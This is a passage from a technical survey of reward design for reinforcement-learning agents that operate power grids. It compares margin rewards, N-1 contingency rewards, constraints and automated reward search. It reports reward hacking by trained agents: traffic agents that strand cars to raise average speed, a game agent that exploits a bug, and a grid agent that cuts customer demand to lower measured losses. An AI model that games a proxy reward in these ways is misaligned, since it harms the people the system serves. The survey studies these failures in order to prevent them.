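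Using expected lost load as the true reward would be a harder test, because it differs between running states. The earlier redispatch would then count against the margin reward, because it made the supply far safer but lowered the coded reward.

When the proxy does correlate with the true reward, Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much a new policy improves on the reference:

true gain / σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

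Here r is the correlation, each σ is a standard deviation under the reference policy, and χ² measures how differently the new policy divides its time among states and actions. The formula guarantees an improvement only if the proxy gain is large enough relative to the change in behaviour.

The margin-seeking policy gains 0.285 points per step over the cautious one, counting the steps after a blackout as zero. With r = 0.68, this gain guarantees longer survival only if χ² is below about 0.021. If the cautious policy had backup lines open 1 per cent of the time, a new policy with the same gain would lose the guarantee by having them open more than 2.4 per cent of the time, even if it changed nothing else.

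### When more optimisation does harm

Training on a proxy can improve an agent at first and make it worse later. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured this effect by varying how strongly a policy pursues its proxy. In one version, they added a bonus of size α for random behaviour and gradually reduced it. They defined the optimisation pressure as e^−α, which approaches 1 as the bonus disappears.

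The "normalised drop height" uses a scale on which the worst possible policy has a true return of 0 and the best has a true return of 1. It is the highest true return at any optimisation pressure minus the true return at full pressure. If an agent progressed from doing nothing to the cautious policy and then to the margin-seeking one, its survival on this scale would be 0, 0.977 and 0.853, a drop of about 0.12. If it later found the far-sighted policy, the drop height would be zero, because the measure does not count a temporary decline. An operator who had deployed the agent during that decline would still have had more blackouts.

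Karwowski and colleagues tested small artificial environments, such as grids of squares, trees and networks with random transitions. For each environment, they drew two random reward functions, used one as the true reward and mixed in increasing amounts of the other to make ten proxies. The true return eventually fell in 19.3 per cent of their 30,400 cases. This percentage doesn't estimate the danger for the margin reward, because people don't choose grid rewards at random.

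Their explanation is more relevant to the grid. A policy's return depends linearly on how often it takes each action in each state. The possible frequencies form a solid with flat faces, and some corner always has the highest return. If a designer makes the proxy slightly less accurate, the best corner usually stays the same. Past a critical point, a different corner becomes the best, and the best policy changes abruptly. A small flaw in a reward may therefore do no harm on one grid but change the agent's whole strategy on another.

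They also found smaller drops for agents with lower discount factors, but their experiments applied the same discount to the true return. Grid operators care about a blackout next week almost as much as one today, so a low discount factor makes a grid agent's objective less accurate. No grid study seems to have measured the drop height for the margin reward.

### Treating a means as an end

Designers reward margins because spare capacity helps prevent blackouts, not because it is valuable in itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that rewarding a means even slightly can produce the worst possible policy.

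The example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where it earns nothing and has a small chance ε at each step of moving to an intermediate state. In the intermediate state, it loses 1 point per step and can either stay or move on to the goal, where it earns M points and returns to the common state. The best policy is to move on to the goal every time.

Suppose M is 20 and the designer gives the intermediate state +1 instead of −1, because it leads to the goal.

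| | ε = 1/15 | ε = 1/50 |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps per round trip | 17 | 52 |
| Proxy reward per step if the agent moves on | 1.24 | 0.40 |
| Proxy reward per step if the agent stays | 1 | 1 |
| True reward per step if the agent moves on | 1.12 | 0.37 |
| True reward per step if the agent stays | −1 | −1 |

The designer's error is the same size whether ε is 1/15 or 1/50. At 1/15, the agent still moves on from the intermediate state. At 1/50, the goal is so rare that the agent earns more proxy reward by staying in that state for ever, even though this gives it the lowest possible true reward.

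Marklund and colleagues say that a proxy "conflates" reward and value if, after rescaling, it equals

(1 − β) × true reward + β × value

where β is above 0 and at most 1. The value of a state is the total reward an optimal agent can expect from there, relative to its long-run average. With M = 20 and ε = 1/50, a β of just over 7 per cent is enough to make the agent stay.

The margin reward doesn't fit this definition. Its problem is that it estimates value poorly. In the earlier example of a city with two unequal lines, opening the smaller one leaves the immediate survival reward unchanged but lowers the value, because the city loses its backup. A proxy that conflated reward and value would therefore score the state with the open line lower, but the coded reward scores it higher.

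Marklund and colleagues identify two conditions that make the failure they describe likely: some states offer a high reward but can't be visited often, and others have a high value but a low immediate reward and are easy to stay in. Neither condition holds on a grid where the true reward is survival, because every step with the power on earns the same reward and an agent can keep large margins while supplying customers.

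Both conditions could hold if the agent also scheduled maintenance. Before taking a line out of service, an operator may have to pay to redispatch generators to make room on the other lines. The redispatched state has a high value because it makes the maintenance possible, and the operator could stay in it indefinitely. The benefit comes only occasionally, when the maintenance is finished. An agent rewarded mainly for margins might keep paying for redispatch and never take the line out of service. Grid2Op's agents don't face this choice because the environment imposes any planned maintenance.

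Asking operators to compare grid states might not solve the problem. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps and take future consequences into account, a standard method of learning rewards from their choices recovers the value function, up to a constant. Operators have to consider what might happen next to judge a grid state well, so a reward learned from their choices could also treat a means as an end.

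### Faster traffic but stranded cars

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found a clear case of this sort of error in traffic control. They simulated a motorway with a slip road, where a learning agent controlled some of the cars and a model of human driving controlled the rest. They wanted short journeys but rewarded the agent for a high average speed.

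Small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed motorway traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road instead of merging. The average speed rose because most cars were already on the motorway, but the average journey time also rose because the stopped cars were stuck.

Average speed can hide a stranded car, just as the margin reward can hide an overloaded line. If twenty cars are travelling at 90 kilometres an hour, and one stops while the other nineteen speed up to 100, the average rises from 90 to 95.

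Pan and colleagues tested nine flawed proxies in traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and a video game. Five led to worse results on the true objective, and in four of those the decline was sudden as the neural networks grew. The other four, including one that penalised acceleration too lightly, did no harm. Pan and colleagues classify the flaws as giving the right quantities the wrong weights, measuring a different quantity, or measuring over too small a scope. The margin reward has the last two flaws, since it measures line loading instead of blackouts and ignores voltage and busbar couplers.

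The effect of network size is a reason to interpret the grid experiments cautiously. Van der Sar and colleagues found little difference between the margin and constant rewards for agents trained on 100,000 decisions. A more capable agent might find ways to increase margin while reducing survival, which these agents missed.

Laidlaw and colleagues later measured the damage in this traffic simulator, using total journey time as the true objective. They trained five agents for each method and reported the median result.

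| Policy | True reward, in thousands |
|---|---|
| Model of human driving | −2.28 |
| Trained on average speed | −57.38 |
| Trained on average speed, with a penalty for departing from human driving | −1.15 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 |

With human drivers, higher speeds went with shorter journeys because people hardly ever stop on a slip road indefinitely. The correlation broke down once the agent started stopping there. Operators' records could be misleading for a similar reason. RTE's operators rarely open lines except for maintenance, so their records would provide little evidence of how well margins track security when an agent opens lines often.

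Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, used the same traffic task to test a way of correcting a proxy. They trained the agent on average speed, then paired its runs with runs from a reference policy that imitated human drivers. A simulated judge with access to the true reward picked the better run in each pair. The program learned a correction to the reward from these choices, mainly by lowering the reward for behaviour that the judge had rejected. They then trained the agent again on the corrected reward.

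The method worked well in traffic, but traffic was the only one of the four environments where it didn't significantly outperform every alternative. After two corrections, learning a whole reward from comparisons did about as well there, though its later results were less stable. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that the agent's policy, once it stops changing, does at least as well as the reference policy. The proof assumes that the judge makes no mistakes and accounts for how far each choice falls short of the best one.

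This method could expose the margin-seeking policy by pairing it with the cautious one, but only if the judge saw what happened when each remaining line failed. In an episode without a blackout, a human judge might not notice that the agent had given up backup lines.

### Lower costs, lower losses and line limits

*PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides closer comparisons from power systems. In its transmission task, an agent decides every half hour which of 54 generators to run and how much each should produce, on a grid with 118 buses and 186 lines. The agent is rewarded for keeping operating costs low, and the benchmark separately records overloaded lines and shortages of reserve generating capacity.

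| Method | Cost per day | Steps with an overload | Steps with too little reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, rewarded for low cost | £1.58 million | 35.5% | 7.3% |
| Cheapest generators first | £2.89 million | 12.4% | 1.0% |
| PPO with adjustable penalties for violations | £3.50 million | 5.9% | 0% |
| All generators on | £4.34 million | 3.5% | 0% |

During training, the first agent's costs fell, but overloads and reserve shortages became more common. If avoiding overloads is the true objective and the cheapest-first rule is the reference, the trained agent did much worse than the reference. This shows that training can make violations of a safety requirement more common when the reward leaves that requirement out. The margin reward leaves out reserves and voltage, so the same could happen to them. A margin term would have discouraged many of the overloads, so the result isn't evidence against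 rewarding margins.

In the distribution task, an agent reduces or postpones the demand of six flexible customers on a local network with 33 buses. It is rewarded for keeping energy losses in the lines low, and voltage should stay between 94 and 106 per cent of its intended value. According to the task description, lower losses often push voltages closer to these limits, but the results don't show this conflict.

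| Method | Losses per day | Buses outside the voltage limits per step |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 2.89 MWh | 0.207 |
| PPO, rewarded for low losses | 1.94 MWh | 0.0003 |
| SAC, another algorithm, with the same reward | 2.32 MWh | 0.055 |
| PPO with an adjustable voltage penalty | 2.41 MWh | 0.017 |

The PPO agent cut losses by about a third and almost eliminated the voltage violations, although its reward didn't include voltage. This is probably because power on this network flows outwards from one substation, so voltage falls along the lines. Lower demand means less current, which reduces both the losses and the voltage drop. In Spain in 2025, voltage was already high, and reducing the current on lines raised it further. A reward for lightly loaded lines therefore conflicts with voltage control when voltage is closer to its upper limit.

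The distribution agent's reward has a more serious omission. It counts only line losses, so it does not penalize the agent for cutting demand. *PowerZooJax* reports that the agent permanently cut about 17 megawatt-hours of demand per day and postponed another 11, while reducing losses by less than 1 megawatt-hour. Flexible customers may have agreed to such cuts, and the task limits how much the agent can cut from each. But if the true objective includes energy not delivered, the agent improved its proxy by withholding about 18 times as much energy as it saved.

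### Wrong rewards, simulator errors and weak training

A poor result alone doesn't show that a reward is misaligned. The reward may rank outcomes wrongly, as average speed did in the traffic experiment. The agent may also exploit a fault in the simulator. In the video game that Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt used, some agents rewarded for staying alive without shooting triggered a bug that held their plane at the start of the level while the game continued. Or the agent may have learned too little. In the distribution task, PPO with the voltage penalty had higher losses and more voltage violations than PPO without it. The penalty can't have required this result, because a policy that was better on both counts was available.

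Researchers can often separate these explanations by comparing the proxy returns of the failed agent and a better policy. If the failed agent's return is higher, the reward ranks the two policies wrongly. If its return is lower, weak training is the likelier cause, because the agent also did worse on the reward it was trained to maximize. To detect a simulator error, researchers can run the agent's decisions through a second simulator and check whether the good results disappear.

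The earlier examples of hidden overloads and open backup lines show that the margin reward ranks some outcomes wrongly, and without the game-over rule it would favour opening every line. But no published experiment has shown a trained agent increasing its margin return by surviving for less time.

There also seems to be no published case of an agent trained on the margin reward exploiting a bug in Grid2Op, although running without backup does look safe in environments that have no random outages.

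The evidence for weak training is much stronger. One of the 2019 competition winners learned very slowly at first despite receiving a reward at every step, and the PPO agents that van der Sar and colleagues trained on the margin reward did worse than a greedy search with the same actions.

Those PPO agents probably also had a lower margin return than the greedy search. They survived 87.31 per cent of the steps, while the greedy search survived all of them, so they would have needed 14.5 per cent more reward per surviving step to match its return. If the greedy search averaged 0.75 per line, they would have needed 0.86. With equally loaded lines, that means lowering every loading from 0.50 to about 0.38, which is implausible for agents that acted only when a line was above 95 per cent of its limit and could only rearrange substations. Poor learning therefore explains most of their blackouts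 better than successful pursuit of the wrong reward does.

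## Rewards and constraints closer to blackout risk

If weak training causes most of these agents' blackouts, a better reward won't prevent many of them yet, but the reward will matter more as agents improve. The most direct way to improve the reward is to calculate what would happen if a line failed and include the result.

### Simulating the loss of a line

Grid2Op has a reward for this purpose, N1Reward. As RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.n1Reward* shows, it copies the state of the grid at each step, disconnects one line the user has chosen, recalculates the flows and returns the highest loading on any line. For the three identical lines supplying a city at 0.75 of their limits, it would return 1.125, although no line is overloaded yet.

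A higher N1Reward means more danger, so an agent trained to maximise it would learn to make the grid less secure. The example in the documentation still sets it as the environment's reward. The function also returns −1 when the power-flow calculation fails, so reversing the sign would reward those failures. An outage that leads to a loading of 0.8 would then score −0.8 and one that leads to 1.2 would score −1.2, but an outage with no power-flow solution, perhaps because the voltage would collapse, would score +1. A designer has to replace that value with a large penalty before training.

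N1Reward also tests only one line. LightSim2Grid, a faster power-flow solver for Grid2Op, includes a more complete version called N1ContingencyReward. According to RTE's *Source code for lightsim2grid.rewards.n1ContingencyReward*, it removes each line in turn and counts the outages after which all lines stay within their limits, treating a failed calculation as unsafe. The earlier redispatch between two power stations, which lowered the coded reward, would raise this count from four safe outages to all six.

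Idle lines can't offset an overload in this count, but the count ignores severity. In the earlier example of two unequal lines, losing the larger one causes an overload if the smaller one is in service and an immediate blackout if the agent has opened it. Both cases count as one unsafe outage. If the program also treats the loss of an open line as harmless, the score is one out of two whether or not the smaller line is open, so the agent gets no penalty for removing the backup.

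The reward requires one extra power-flow calculation per line at every step. Over a four-week episode, that is about 161,000 calculations on a grid with 20 lines and 1.5 million on one with 186. To save time, the user can choose the DC approximation, which doesn't calculate voltages, or test only some lines. But the agent's actions change which outages are dangerous, so a list of lines chosen in advance may miss some of them.

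A full N-1 check would also have to include generators. Under the European rule, it would account for operators' remedial actions, so the program would have to search for a remedy after each outage. At the speed of the greedy search that van der Sar and colleagues tested, finding the best single action for each of 20 outages would take 7.4 seconds. This is fast enough for a decision every five minutes, but 100,000 training decisions would take more than eight days, compared with six to eight hours for one of their ordinary training runs.

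The activation threshold would also have to change. In the redispatch example, no line was above 0.7 of its limit, so a program that calls the agent only when a line reaches 0.95 of its limit would never have called it to restore N-1 security.

Some developers preserve redundancy by restricting the agent's actions instead. Van der Sar and colleagues describe a rule, used by de Mol and colleagues, that requires every busbar in use to have at least two lines, so that losing one doesn't cut it off. The rule needs no extra calculations while the agent runs, but it doesn't guarantee that the remaining line can carry the load. The winners of the 2023 competition chose some of their agent's actions by searching for those that best limited the effect of a possible attack on a line.

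Researchers can also measure N-1 security without training on it. Grid2Op can calculate extra rewards at each step and report them separately, so they could train an agent on the margin reward and also record how many single outages the grid would survive. If margins rose while that number fell, the agent would be gaining reward at the expense of N-1 security. Even a perfect N-1 score would leave some risk from double outages, as the Polish grid model showed.

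### Putting safety in a separate constraint

A designer can also keep the reward and limit how often dangerous events happen. In RL2Grid, Marchesini and colleagues keep their usual reward, including its margin term, and record safety costs separately. One set of tasks records a cost when production falls short of demand or part of the grid becomes isolated, and sets the limit at zero. Another records a cost of 1 per step for each line that is overloaded or that the simulator has disconnected because of an overload, and limits the total per episode. Lightly loaded lines can't offset these costs, but an overload of 1 per cent counts the same as one of 90 per cent.

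The agent then maximises

objective = return − λ × (cost − threshold)

where λ, the Lagrangian multiplier, is a penalty that training adjusts. It rises while the cost is above the threshold and falls towards zero while the cost is below it, so the designer doesn't have to guess the right penalty.

Suppose the threshold is 50 and the agent can follow a risky policy, with a return of 100 and a cost of 80, or a safe one, with a return of 90 and a cost of 40. The agent prefers the safe policy once λ is above 0.25. If λ starts at zero and changes in each round by 0.05 times the excess cost, one round of the risky policy raises λ to 1.5 and the agent switches to the safe one. The cost is now 10 below the threshold, so λ falls by 0.5 per round. After three rounds λ is back at zero and the agent returns to the risky policy. The average cost over the four rounds is 50, so the agent meets the constraint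 on average while breaking it every fourth round.

With a threshold of zero, this update can never lower λ, because the cost can't be negative. A loss of supply also ends the episode, so an episode's total cost is at most 2. The constraint therefore works like a game-over penalty that keeps growing as long as there are any blackouts. In the earlier experiments with an opponent, a very large penalty did worst.

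Constrained agents have done badly so far. In RL2Grid, they struggled even on the 14-substation grid and had worse overloads than agents without constraints. *MARL2GRID-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and also trained three cooperating agents, each controlling part of the grid. The table shows the average share of the episode the agents survived on two years of test data.

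| | No constraint | No loss of supply allowed | Limit on overloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent (PPO) | 38% | 4% | 1% |
| Three agents (MAPPO, a cooperative version of PPO) | 79% | 19% | 4% |

An agent that did nothing survived 18 per cent of the episode. The constrained agents kept to their limits better than those in RL2Grid, but an early blackout makes the overload limit easier to meet because the limit is a fixed total of 50 per episode. An agent that survives all 8,064 steps can have one overloaded line in 0.6 per cent of them, while an agent that fails after 4 per cent of the episode can have one in about 15 per cent of its steps. Designers could prevent this by continuing to penalise the agent after game over, as the competition's cost does.

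The poor results are better evidence of training difficulties than of a flaw in the constraints. Agents trained with a constraint against losing supply lost it much sooner than unconstrained agents did, so training failed to find better policies that existed.

*MARL2GRID-TR* also contains some of the better evidence for rewarding margins on a large grid. Marchesini and colleagues trained agents to control generators and batteries on a 118-substation grid using only the linear margin reward, LinesCapacityReward. A single PPO agent survived 67 per cent of the test period, compared with 29 per cent for doing nothing and 34 per cent for a rule that only reconnected lines. But a different algorithm with the same reward survived only 25 per cent, and the study did not train an agent on survival for comparison.

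For topology actions, the benchmark has the same kind of documentation error as L2RPNReward. According to the text, the overload term penalises overloads, but the printed formula is positive for an overloaded line and zero for a connected line within its limit, so implementing it as printed would reward overloads.

### Rewarding several objectives together

Lautenbacher and colleagues combined line loading with objectives for staying close to the standard grid layout and switching rarely. The layout reward depends on how many substations have an element on a different busbar from the standard layout. It is positive when none do, a small penalty when a few do, and a larger penalty when many do. The switching reward works the same way for the number of actions within an interval, such as an hour or a day. The standard layout does not split substations, which usually preserves backup, so the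 layout reward encourages security without simulating outages.

Each agent maximises a weighted sum of the three rewards. The program trains agents with different weights, choosing the next weights where it expects the largest improvement, and keeps each agent that is best for some set of weights. The researchers then picked the agent that survived longest, excluding those trained on a single objective. They used a five-substation grid with week-long episodes to compare it with an agent trained only on line loading.

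| Random line outages | Share survived, several objectives | Share survived, line loading only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.83% | 82.66% |
| Up to two a day | 97.68% | 58.61% |
| Up to four a day | 90.33% | 66.47% |

With half the usual training, the shares without outages were 95.27 and 73.39 per cent.

The gaps are large, but selection could explain part of them, because the researchers compared the best of several agents trained on multiple objectives with one trained on line loading. If survival varied evenly between 60 and 100 per cent across training runs, the average agent would survive 80 per cent of the episode and the best of five would average 93 per cent, even if the extra objectives had no effect. The test also used only two scenarios. The agents trained on multiple objectives did better with two outages a day than with none, and those trained on line loading did better with four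 than with two, so chance probably had a large influence.

In a weighted sum, extra margin can still offset lost backup. The layout penalty also depends only on how many substations change, so it is the same for a change that removes a backup and one that prevents a blackout.

### Letting a language model write the reward

Lautenbacher and colleagues used survival to choose among weights. *Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026) uses the competition's operating-cost score to choose among entire reward formulas, which a language-model agent writes as short programs.

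The language-model agent reads the simulator's code and a description of the task, then proposes several rewards. For each one, a separate program trains a new PPO policy on the 14-substation grid, which takes about 11 minutes, and scores it on 16 four-week scenarios. The program records the score, any error messages and how each term of the reward changed during training. The agent searches these records, writes notes on what went wrong and proposes the next rewards. A fixed schedule determines when it refines the best reward and when it starts afresh. The agent can't run or change the scoring program, and its instructions warn against a reward that rises while the score does not.

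Li and colleagues compared this method with five earlier ones that follow fixed rules about which past rewards to reuse. All six used the same language model and tried up to 128 rewards. The new method's best score was 192.8 per cent above the average for the other five. Its policy completed the most four-week scenarios, while the policy from one other method completed a few and those from the other four completed none.

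The percentage makes the improvement seem more impressive than it is. Scores can't exceed 100, so the other methods must have averaged 34 or less. The percentage also depends on the scale's zero point, which is the score for doing nothing. If the other methods averaged 10, for example, the new one would score about 29. Measured from the bottom of the scale, at −100, the same improvement would be 17.5 per cent.

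The grid experiment had no human-written reward for comparison, so it doesn't show whether the search found anything better than the margin reward. Li and colleagues don't print the winning formula, but they write that a reward has to turn survival into "a per-step signal on the loading margin", which suggests that the search found another form of margin reward.

Each policy trained for only 10,240 steps, slightly more than one four-week episode, so the search favours rewards that agents can learn from quickly. A reward that looks best after so little training might have flaws that an agent would discover only after more steps.

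The scores may also be too high, because the researchers used the same 16 scenarios to choose the best of the 128 rewards and to report its result. The other methods had the same advantage, so the comparison may still be fair, but the winning policy would probably score lower on new scenarios.

Automated search can correct a reward that tracks the score poorly, but the score is itself a proxy for blackout risk. A policy that gives up backup lines can score well if none of the remaining lines fail in the 16 scenarios, and this environment has no opponent to disconnect them. The more rewards the search tries, the more likely it is to find one that raises the score without lowering blackout risk.

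A better score would help, and the search could use one without changing its method. For example, the scoring program could take one grid state per day from each scenario and test the loss of each of the 20 lines. This would add at most 8,960 power-flow calculations per reward, about 6 per cent of the number already needed to train and score a policy that survives every scenario.

### Warning the operators

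In the 2021 competition, agents could also ask for human help. Van der Sar and colleagues explain that an agent got a positive alarm score if it raised an alarm in reasonable time before a game over, and a negative one if it didn't. The score was higher if the agent identified which of the grid's three areas was in trouble. An "attention budget" limited how often agents could raise alarms.

The winning agent first tried topology actions, then redispatch, then line disconnections, and raised an alarm if it couldn't remove the overload. The second-placed team combined fixed rules with a neural network. The third-placed agent used tree search, which could detect trouble early because it already simulated future steps.

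The alarm score rewards an agent for predicting its own failure rather than preventing it. Nobody in the simulator responds to an alarm, so the score can't measure whether the warning would have helped. On a real grid, an alarm could give operators time to take measures the agent would avoid, such as the cut in demand that could have contained the 2003 blackout.

How early an alarm goes off also depends on what triggers it. In Ohio, an alarm based on simulated outages could have gone off when the grid lost N-1 security, about an hour before the wider cascade. One based on overloads would have gone off at least 26 minutes later.

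### What each approach measures

| Approach | Line loading | Possible outages | Lost demand | Voltage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coded margin reward | All lines, but the sum can hide an overload | No | Only through game over | No |
| N1Reward | Highest loading after one outage | One chosen line | No | Only if the calculation fails |
| N1ContingencyReward | Overloads after each outage | Every line, one at a time | No | Only if the calculation fails |
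| Supply constraint | No | No | Whether any is lost, but not how much | No |
| Overload constraint | Number of overloaded lines | No | No | No |
| Several objectives | All lines | Indirectly, through the standard layout | Only through game over | No |
| Search guided by the competition score | Indirectly, through energy losses and blackouts | Only outages that occur in the scenarios | Yes, until the scenario ends | No |
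| Alarm score | Indirectly, through the risk of game over | Only outages that occur in the scenarios | Whether game over follows | No |

Voltage would be fairly easy to add to N1ContingencyReward because the solver already calculates it at every substation after each outage, unless the user chooses the DC approximation. The reward doesn't currently use these voltages, but a designer could count an outage as unsafe if any of them left its normal range. This still wouldn't catch every voltage problem, as the early disconnections in Spain showed.

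None of these approaches estimates how much power customers would lose in outages that haven't happened yet. That would require simulating the cascade after each possible outage and weighting the lost demand by the outage's probability, as Rezaei and colleagues do in their risk formula. This would probably be too slow to run at every training step on a large grid, but researchers could run it on a sample of grid states from each trained agent and choose the agent with the lowest estimated risk.
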